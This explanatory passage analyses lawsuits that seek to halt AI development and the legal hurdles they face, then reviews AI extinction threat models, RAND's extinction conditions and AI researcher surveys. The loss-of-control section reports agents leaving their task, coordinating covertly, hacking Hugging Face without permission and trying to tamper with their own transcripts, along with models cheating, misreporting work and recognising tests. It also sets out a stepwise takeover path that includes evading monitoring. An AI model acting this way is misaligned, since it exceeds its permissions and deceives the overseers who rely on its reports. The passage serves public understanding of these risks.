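In California, an interference with a public right must be substantial and unreasonable to count as a public nuisance. Judges can stop a nuisance before it does any damage, but they usually want a high probability of serious harm. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine, although nobody had yet fallen ill. Experts had explained how the ground could sink, breaking open the waste trenches and releasing the chemicals.

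The AI plaintiffs argue that the risk of a future disaster is already a harm. Matthew Platkin, the nonprofits' lawyer, said the companies are causing a nuisance now "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. One of the eight state suits lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", along with lost loved ones and cyberattacks, among the irreparable harms that the public *has suffered*, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

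Courts have long treated a store of dynamite in a crowded town as a nuisance, even if it has not exploded. But everyone agrees that dynamite can explode, and a judge can estimate how many houses an explosion would destroy. The AI companies would say that the plaintiffs have yet to show that AI models pose a comparable danger.

Nuisance claims against technology companies can succeed when the harm has already happened. Tom's Hardware reports that New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance order against Meta in August, on top of a $375 million penalty, in a case about children's safety. The AI plaintiffs' evidence of past hacking could support a similar order to prevent more hacking. A freeze on all stronger models would go much further, and the plaintiffs would probably have to show a risk of a larger disaster to justify it.

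Johnson writes that judges rarely forbid conduct solely for being unreasonably dangerous, partly because a person can drive carelessly all day without hurting anyone, and partly because regulators and the police usually deal with such dangers first. He found a few exceptions, and the most useful to the AI plaintiffs is a Kentucky case from 1946, in which a railway company sued a coal company for removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountain beside its track. The trial judge refused to intervene, because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeal court reversed the decision, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

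That sentence strongly favours plaintiffs who want to stop AI development, but taken literally it would also let a judge ban the trains, since they sometimes kill people too. The judges were considering a particular mountain that could collapse in a familiar way, and their order affected only one mine. Johnson describes an older case, from 1892, in which a New York judge refused to stop a neighbour's blasting and invited the plaintiff to come back with better evidence. A judge might well give the nonprofits the same answer.

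### The negligence formula

American lawyers often use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A precaution is reasonable if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, P × L is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million expected deaths. At $5 million per life, a figure Johnson takes from economists' studies of dangerous jobs, that comes to $400 trillion. A freeze on AI development that cost $10 trillion and removed the whole risk would be worth it as long as P was above about 1 in 4,000. But if P is one in a million, the expected loss is only $40 billion, far less than the freeze would cost.

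So the companies would gain little by arguing about the value of a life or the cost of a freeze. They would do better to argue that the 1 percent is not evidence of anything. They could also argue that P × L should count only the risk that the precaution removes. If other developers kept building AI and the freeze removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save 8 million expected lives rather than 80 million. The loss of any cures that AI would have found during the freeze should also be counted in B.

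Johnson shows that the formula can settle little when its inputs are guesses. Judge Richard Posner had applied similar reasoning to a particle accelerator on Long Island, assuming a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of catastrophe, and found a net loss to society of $100 million. When Johnson changed two of Posner's inputs, the yearly value of the research and the value of a life, by less than half each, the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. If humanity is given infinite value, the result is even less stable, because raising the probability of catastrophe from zero to one in a trillion raises the expected loss from zero to infinity.

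### When a probability counts as evidence

Judges use factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough under Federal Rule 702. They ask whether anyone can test the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it.

A bare probability of extinction does badly on the criteria of testing and error rates. A weather forecaster can show that it rained on about 30 percent of the days when she predicted a 30 percent chance of rain, but nobody can produce such a record for human extinction. The Supreme Court has also said that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word. Most estimates of p(doom) fit that description fairly well.

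Johnson thinks these factors generally don't work in doomsday cases. If the black-hole theory were correct, a decisive test would have destroyed the planet, so no court could have used the result. He also distrusts general acceptance, because the physicists who said the collider was safe wanted to use it. AI has a similar problem, since many of the best-informed witnesses own shares in AI companies and others have built their careers on warning about AI.

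An expert can sometimes calculate the probability of an event that has never happened. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. An AI expert could measure how often agents escape a test environment. But she would also need to know how often an escaped system could gain enough power to kill everyone, and if she had to guess that number, her estimate of the probability of extinction would also be a guess. A court could still admit her testimony about the escapes.

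Rule 403 lets a federal judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Testimony about extinction is an obvious candidate for exclusion, especially where the claims do not depend on it, as in Elon Musk's case. The rule matters less when a judge decides without a jury, as with injunctions. Judges also tend to apply the rules of evidence more loosely to requests for temporary orders, because they must decide them quickly. Florida and California have their own versions of both rules, so the state suits would face similar obstacles.

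### When a company's words count against it

Plaintiffs can avoid some of these problems by quoting the defendants. A statement made outside court is normally inadmissible as proof of what it asserts, because it is hearsay. Under Federal Rule 801(d)(2), however, a party's own statement can be used against it, and so can a statement its employee made, while employed there, about a matter within the employee's job. Courts don't generally require such statements to meet the standards for expert opinions, so a judge might admit a chief executive's estimate of a 25 percent risk but exclude the same estimate from a professor.

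Whether a warning can be used as evidence against OpenAI depends partly on who gave it and when. According to WPTV (2026), Florida's motion quotes a warning by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that nobody is ready for what will follow if machines keep getting smarter this quickly. OpenAI would struggle to keep that warning out of evidence, because Pachocki was talking about his own field while working for the defendant. The motion also quotes Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, but their statements don't count as OpenAI's, because Coxon had left the company before he made his accusation and Hubinger works for Anthropic.

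It is less clear whether Paul Christiano's statement could be used against OpenAI. WPTV quotes him as writing that he did not think OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He wrote this on joining the board and called it a personal statement, so the company could argue that he wasn't speaking for it. Sam Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world predates OpenAI. Florida could use it against Altman, whom it sued personally, but the nonprofits sued only companies.

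California's rule is narrower than the federal one and generally covers only people with authority to speak for the company. It would cover Altman and Dario Amodei at their own companies, but might not cover a researcher posting on social media.

Even an admissible statement may prove less than the plaintiffs want. If Amodei says there is a 25 percent chance of a disastrous outcome, that is good evidence that Anthropic knew of a serious danger, which supports Platkin's use of the word "knowingly". It is weaker evidence that the chance is 25 percent, because Amodei has no more frequency data than anyone else.

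### The political-question objection

OpenAI raised the political-question objection against Hunt. Federal judges accept this objection mainly when the Constitution gives the decision to another branch, or when they have no workable legal standard for deciding the issue. No clause assigns AI safety to Congress or the president alone. The lack of a standard is the more serious difficulty, since no law sets a maximum acceptable risk of extinction.

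Juliana v. United States suggests that a plaintiff can prove a danger and still lose. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government over climate change and asked the court to order a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that the threat was real and that some of the plaintiffs had been injured, but two of the three judges held that designing and supervising such a plan was beyond a court's power. A freeze on AI models would be simpler to write than a national energy plan, but a judge would still have to decide, perhaps for years, which models were safe enough to release.

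The federal doctrine does not bind state judges, but California has a similar one. Its courts can decline to act on Unfair Competition Law claims that would draw them into complex economic policy that legislators or regulators are better placed to handle. The companies will probably ask the court to do so. The nonprofits could reply that they want the court to stop a nuisance, which courts have done for centuries, and that the federal government has declined to regulate AI on a large scale.

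Johnson's stronger reply is that if judges always refuse such cases, no one can challenge in court scientists' collective decisions about how much danger to impose on everyone else. He worries just as much that if judges stop any project whose safety they cannot understand, anyone with a frightening enough theory could halt any sufficiently complicated research.

### Getting a temporary order

A plaintiff who wants protection before trial must show that the case is likely to succeed and that waiting would do too much harm. The Supreme Court held in 2008, in a case about naval sonar and whales, that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, in federal court. The judge must also consider the hardship to each side and the public interest.

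Extinction is plainly irreparable, but it is hard to prove that it is likely. Johnson examined a more lenient test, under which a plaintiff needs only to raise "serious questions" if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour. The end of the world would outweigh any delay to a physics experiment, so the result depended on whether the questions were serious, and a judge might have ten days to learn enough particle physics to decide. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision limits the use of this test in federal court, since a plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

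According to WPTV, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier argues that when the state enforces a law that expressly authorises injunctions, it does not have to prove irreparable harm separately or show that money damages would be inadequate. He says it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning. If the judge agrees, Florida can get a temporary order by showing that OpenAI probably deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, without proving anything about the end of civilisation.

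That would help most with the requests about children and advertising. An injunction should fit the violation, so a misleading advertisement for ChatGPT is a poor reason to stop OpenAI from developing its next model. Uthmeier would need to connect the development of new models to an unfair practice he can probably prove. The recent hacking incidents seem more useful for that than warnings about extinction.

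California's courts weigh the plaintiff's likelihood of success against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. If a government body is reasonably likely to win under a law that authorises injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant rebuts this. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, could invoke this presumption, but the nonprofits could not because they are private plaintiffs.

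A private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction in California must also normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Five of the world's largest technology companies could claim enormous losses from a freeze. Unless the judge set the bond very low, the nonprofits might win the order but be unable to afford the bond.

### Judging the people instead of the science

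Because judges cannot check the science themselves, Johnson proposes that they examine how a scientific community reached its conclusion about safety. They would ask whether the theory is new or changing quickly, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, and whether the people involved were affected by groupthink or wishful thinking or had something to gain. His model is the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, in which investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that hit the wing.

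Judges are good at this kind of inquiry. They can order companies to hand over emails and question engineers under oath about ignored warnings. AI companies would have reason to worry, because their theory is immature, their employees have complained in public, and billions of dollars depend on the next model. Their position is also weaker than CERN's in one respect, because CERN's physicists said there was no danger, while several AI company leaders say there is.

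But Johnson's method measures how far to trust a safety assessment, and an untrustworthy assessment does not mean that the danger is large. Johnson thought the result looked "unpromising for CERN", although he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth. If applied to both sides, the method would also count against the plaintiffs' witnesses, because their theories about superintelligence are new and they often belong to small communities that share the same fears.

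### The necessity defence

Extinction claims can also come up in criminal trials, if protesters who block an AI company's entrance argue that it was necessary. The requirements vary by state, but a defendant usually has to show that she faced an imminent harm, reasonably expected her act to prevent it, had no legal alternative, and did less harm by breaking the law than she avoided. Blocking a door for an afternoon is unlikely to prevent extinction, even if the danger is real and close. A prosecutor can also point to the pending suits to halt AI development as a legal alternative.

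## Which technical threat models stand behind the claims?

Researchers use the term "threat model" for a step-by-step account of how AI could kill everyone, with reasons to believe each step. The account names who or what would do the harm, the abilities they would need, the safeguards that would have to fail, and the damage that would follow.

Five threat models come up most often. AI could help people make biological weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. Developers could lose control of a system whose goals differ from theirs. AI could take over the research that improves AI, which would increase the other dangers and make them arrive sooner. And people could hand over so many decisions to machines that they gradually lose their influence over the future. Researchers have good evidence for the early steps of several of these threat models, but very little evidence that those steps would lead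 to human extinction.

Two recent reviews cover most of these threat models. More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations (PR Newswire, 2026, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). It came out in February, five months before AI agents hacked Hugging Face. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), expresses more alarm. Its 22 authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*.

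### Help with biological weapons

In this threat model, an AI gives a small group of people who want to start a pandemic the expertise they lack. The AI would have to do more than repeat textbook facts, because beginners mostly fail when an experiment goes wrong and they don't know why. Its safeguards would also have to fail, unless the group used a model that had none. The group would have to make and release the pathogen without anyone stopping them, and the disease would have to spread faster than doctors could respond.

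There is fairly good evidence that models can give relevant help. According to the International AI Safety Report, they can write laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions. But its experts were very unsure how much this raises the real risk, because such weapons are hard to make in practice (Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This was a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that the models would have given novices that help.

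Anthropic made a similar distinction in the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

Sceptics often reply that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessors rely on this argument too heavily. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can do difficult laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence about biology,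 since a living virus poses different problems from an explosive.

If someone released an engineered virus, AI might help the defenders less than the attackers. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine. This imbalance would be worse if models that are good at biology arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse.

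### Cyberattack

The attacker here could be a criminal, a government or an AI agent acting on its own. It would need to find weaknesses in computer networks and exploit them quickly, with little human help. The developer's filters would have to miss the attack, and the victim's defences would have to fail.

Cyberattacks using AI are the threat model with the most real cases behind it. The International AI Safety Report describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its post "Path to Astra" that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. The company limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

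A company can limit access only to models it runs itself. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a laboratory prototype of a computer virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The virus uses openly downloadable AI models to break into machines, then uses those machines' processors to work out how to infect more. No developer could stop such a program by closing a customer's account, because the program doesn't use one.

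Defenders can use AI too, and in cybersecurity they might keep up with attackers. Chan and colleagues accept that attacks and countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI systems. But a software company might fix a flaw within hours while a small hospital takes months to install the fix. Restricting the models can also backfire, because the skills that help attackers find weaknesses can also help defenders find them first.

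Even a very successful cyberattack seems unlikely to kill everyone by itself. An attack that shut down power grids and hospitals across a continent could kill a great many people, but farmers elsewhere would still grow food, and engineers would eventually restore the power. Hacking matters more as a step in other threat models, because an AI system that can break into computers can steal money, reach industrial equipment or copy itself to places where its developer can't delete it.

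### Loss of control

The loss-of-control argument has more steps than the others, and people who summarise it often skip some of them:

1. Developers train a capable but misaligned system, with objectives they did not intend.
2. The system makes plans, and its plans go better if nobody corrects it or switches it off.
3. Tests and monitoring fail to reveal the problem.
4. The system gets out of the environment that its developers control.
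5. It copies itself or gains enough money, computers or human helpers that people cannot remove it.
6. It uses that power in a way that kills people or permanently takes away their say in what happens.

The second step doesn't require malice or a survival instinct. A system told to make a company profitable could reason that it will fail if someone turns it off, and that more computing power would help. The same reasoning applies to a wide range of goals, which is why many researchers worry about systems that pursue any goal competently enough.

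There is less evidence for the items further down the list. Drawing partly on the system cards for Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, Chan and colleagues write that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. This is evidence of misaligned behaviour, but not of a stable hidden goal. Testing has become less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to the International AI Safety Report. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still pass every test. Developers also find recent models harder to oversee.

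#### The Hugging Face hack and other incidents

The best-documented case of the fourth step is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board they had set up. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

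Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

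For about a week after the attack, the developer did not know what its own systems had done, and that delay may be the most worrying part of the episode. But the agents did not set out to hurt anyone, as far as the investigators could tell, and OpenAI contained them. The incident is strong evidence that agents will leave their assigned task, work together and hide what they did if that helps them score well. It is little evidence of whether they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

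Other tests and incidents suggest that the hack was not an isolated event. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cyber tests. In September, the institute reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated test runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests". The testers used the model without OpenAI's cyber filters, so customers would presumably see such behaviour less often. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

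Olson (2026) writes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total can include trivial and serious cases, and it means little without the number of tasks the agents performed. Ten thousand incidents would be alarming in a hundred thousand tasks, but would suggest that such behaviour is rare if the agents had performed ten billion.

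### AI that improves AI

People who worry about extinction see recursive self-improvement as an indirect danger because it could produce far more capable systems before anyone has learned to control the current ones.

AI systems already do much of the work in AI research and development. Anthropic reports that the share of its own research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, though it acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish, although they may need hours or days.

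Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could do all of this work at expert level, and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer would have enough computers to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. AI companies now employ thousands. The larger workforce would build better AI systems, which would amount to an even larger workforce. If this loop compresses years of progress into months or less, it is called an "intelligence explosion".

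Whether it happens depends largely on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose an improvement in software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doubled workforce will finish it in three quarters of the time, and progress will speed up. If it takes three times as much research, the workforce will need one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. Economists use a number, *r*, to measure how much progress each increase in research effort produces. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In the two examples, *r* is about 1.7 and 0.6.

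Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, though these are very uncertain. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

A software-driven intelligence explosion may be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, because researchers need computers to run them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. AI systems may also run short of useful data in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow, or be held up by a few tasks that only people can do.

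Training time is another limit, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows why this matters for the most extreme forecasts, in which the growth curve approaches a vertical line. If the first new generation of AI took twelve months to build, the next six, the next three, and so on, there would be no limit to the number of generations within two years. But if every generation took at least three months, there would be at most four a year. Ord concludes that the most explosive growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and much too fast for a legislature to follow. Developers might also get around the limit by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run.

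An intelligence explosion would make the other threats more dangerous. Governments would have less time to prepare for engineered viruses or cyberattacks. People would do less of the research themselves, and could lose the expertise they need to notice problems. A misaligned system could pass its flaws on to its successors, or sabotage them. A country with a small lead in AI could turn that lead into a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

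The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the effects as uncertain. It names human extinction as a possible result of losing control, but only "at the extreme". Journalists who report the paper as a warning about extinction are quoting a small part of it. Most of its argument is about speed, and a reader could accept all of that part without believing that anyone will die.

### Gradual loss of human influence

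"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, describes the last threat model, in which people lose power gradually, without an attack, an escape or a sudden jump in AI ability. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments use it to make decisions because it is faster. Each choice looks sensible at the time. But companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled those roles, ordinary people would have less power to object and might be unable to reverse the change.

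AI would need to be good enough to replace people in most important roles. Safeguards such as elections, labour law and competition between companies would also have to fail. Chan and colleagues give one reason they might fail. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI ran the key functions of the state, that person would need fewer of them.

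The evidence so far is slight. The International AI Safety Report describes early signs that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. On jobs, initial findings suggest that total employment may not fall, though demand for beginners in creative professions is declining. These are real concerns, but they fall far short of showing that a population could lose control of its government. The process would also be hard to test in advance, because the harm comes from many organisations making the same choice.

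A permanent loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not obviously lead to extinction. Humans would die out only if whoever or whatever held power stopped providing what humans need to live.

### What it would take to kill everyone

Most research on AI risk doesn't look beyond the initial catastrophe. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by three researchers at RAND, is the most direct attempt to examine what else would have to happen for every human to die. RAND is an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy.

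The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate, and set aside whether it would want to.

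Nuclear war did not meet their standard. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99995 percent of 8 billion people to leave only 4,000. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find and kill them too.

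The team's third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Factories can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, including the poles, where people could move to survive ordinary climate change. An AI system would have to organise this production and hide it from international monitors.

Vermeer's team found four things that an AI system would need in any of these scenarios:

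- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

People often overlook that an AI system trying to cause human extinction would have to keep running without human workers. A pandemic that killed most power-station workers would also cut off electricity to the data centres, so the system might stop working before it could kill the survivors. To avoid this, it would need robots that could run power plants, repair machines and make spare parts.

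Measured against these conditions, the Hugging Face agents in the 2026 incidents showed some ability to deceive people, since they tried to alter their transcripts. But they had no known objective of harming anyone, controlled no weapons or factories, and ran on computers that OpenAI's staff could switch off.

The RAND study described the heating scenario as "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The study could not determine whether extinction from disease was likely, and did not rule it out. It also considered combinations, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors. A small remaining population might then die out in a later natural disaster.

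The four conditions are probably not all independent, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance that all four hold. If each had a 50 percent chance, multiplying would give about 6 percent. However, a superintelligent system that could build its own robots could probably also deceive people and take over factories, so the real figure might be much closer to 50 percent. But these abilities give no reason to think that the system would want everyone dead.

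The researchers concluded that nobody would cause extinction by accident in their three scenarios. Someone who fears superintelligence could object that people have unintentionally wiped out many species by taking over their habitat, and that machines that no longer needed people might similarly cover the Earth with power plants and data centres. This is a reasonable objection to the first condition, since extinction would then be a side effect. But it makes the last condition more important, because the machines would have to be able to build and maintain an entire industrial economy.

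The study also examined only dangers that people already know about. Vermeer's critics could fairly say that a much more intelligent system might find another method. Nobody can examine a method that nobody has thought of. The possibility of such a method is a reason to be less sure that humanity would survive, but it does not provide a probability of extinction.

### Sceptics' objections and the replies

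The Hugging Face agents went well beyond the targets they were given, and it seems likely that an agent with some other difficult task could also decide that breaking a rule would help. Sceptics can point out that the most dramatic incidents happened in hacking tests, where developers had told agents to break into computers. Such tests push agents towards hacking from the start, so the rate of unauthorised attacks in them probably overstates the rate in ordinary office work.

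Another common objection is that present systems are too unreliable to carry out a long, complicated plan. An agent that loses track of a debugging task is unlikely to run a secret chemical industry for years. This is a good reason to think that today's models will not kill everyone, but it is less reassuring about later ones. In 2023, AI systems could manage AI research tasks lasting only seconds, and they can now complete ones that take human experts hours or days. Unreliability can also cause accidents, though no accident leads to extinction in any of RAND's scenarios.

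The hardest objection to answer seems to be that intelligence does not remove physical limits. A system might design a new machine in an afternoon but still need months to test it, find the materials and build a factory. Chan and colleagues concede that such limits might keep even superhuman systems from greatly speeding up technology, and that AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. That would give people time to notice and respond.

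People who worry about loss of control reply that a system could pay people to do the physical work or trick them into it, and that it might wait to act until it was in a strong position. This makes a takeover easier to imagine, but the system would also have to keep its intentions secret while thousands of people and other AI systems watched what it did. Its chances would depend heavily on how good monitoring is by then. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which suggests that monitoring needs to improve.

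### The five practices in the nonprofits' complaint

The four nonprofits suing the leading AI companies want a court to find five practices unlawful. Each practice corresponds to at least one threat model, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these models than for others.

| Practice | Threat model | Evidence of danger | Evidence that it could lead to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Multiplies the other threats | Good evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research; mixed evidence on whether this would cause an explosion | Indirect: it could make loss of control more likely and leave less time to respond |
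| Trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | Loss of control; gradual loss of human influence | Mostly theoretical, with some support from misaligned behaviour in current models | Weak: nobody has observed such a system, and RAND's conditions are demanding |
| Deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe | Biological weapons; cyberattack | Moderate for biology, where models give relevant help but the added risk is uncertain; strong for the use of AI in cyberattacks | Weak for cyberattack alone; RAND could not rule out extinction through disease |
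| Deploying systems that break into other people's computers | Cyberattack; an early step in loss of control | Strong: agents have done this, although the best-known cases happened during testing | Very weak without further steps |
| Deploying systems that can get beyond their developers' control | Loss of control | Strong for temporary escapes; little evidence that a system could resist removal for long | Weak: the known incidents meet at most one of RAND's four conditions, and only in part |

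## What do AI researchers answer when asked for a probability?

The threat models do not yield a probability that AI will kill everyone, so any estimate has to come from asking people. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of them said 10 percent or more. A year earlier the median was 5 percent.

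Both figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. Neither measures belief in human extinction alone.

### The four rounds

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its survey. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 they have also included three more conferences and a journal. People who publish at these venues do respected AI research, but they have not necessarily studied AI's dangers. In 2023 only about 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

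One question in the 2016 round mentioned extinction. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent.

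In 2022 AI Impacts added a more direct question, which asked how likely future progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. That is close to the usual definition of an existential catastrophe.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer to the direct question | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | not asked | not asked |
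| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |

Only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, which led some critics to think that most respondents had skipped it. In fact AI Impacts gives many of its questions to randomly chosen groups, so that it can ask more questions without making the survey too long. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it. A random group of 149 can represent all the respondents reasonably well, though less precisely than a larger one. (Campaigners have often misquoted the 2022 round, as "Do lawsuits and campaigns represent expert opinion accurately?" explains.)

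For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right because the organisation's 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

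AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, when the answers were almost two years old. The respondents had answered before AI agents hacked Hugging Face and before AI company leaders called for slower progress. AI Impacts says the survey also included too few people from the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents.

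### Four ways of asking in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how answers varied with the wording. Nearly everyone in the 2023 round answered the question about long-run effects and one of three more direct questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
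|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| The same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome from future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |

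The medians are similar, but the means are hard to reconcile. The question that told respondents to assume very powerful AI will exist produced the lowest mean, although that assumption should presumably raise the estimate of anyone who worries about such AI. One plausible reason is that respondents to this question had to divide 100 percent among good, neutral and bad outcomes. The direct questions mentioned only the catastrophe, so nothing prompted people to assign probability to other outcomes.

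Researchers who were asked how likely humanity is to end because people lose control of AI gave a mean of 19.4 percent, while those asked about AI ending humanity through any cause gave 16.2 percent. Loss of control is only one of those causes, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Chance would rarely produce a gap this wide between random groups of this size, and the 2022 round had shown a similar one. Psychologists have long known that people can find an event more likely when its description includes a specific cause, because the cause makes the event easier to imagine. That may have happened here.

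Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question made little difference to the answers. Respondents may expect most of the danger to come within that period, or they may not have paid much attention to the time limit.

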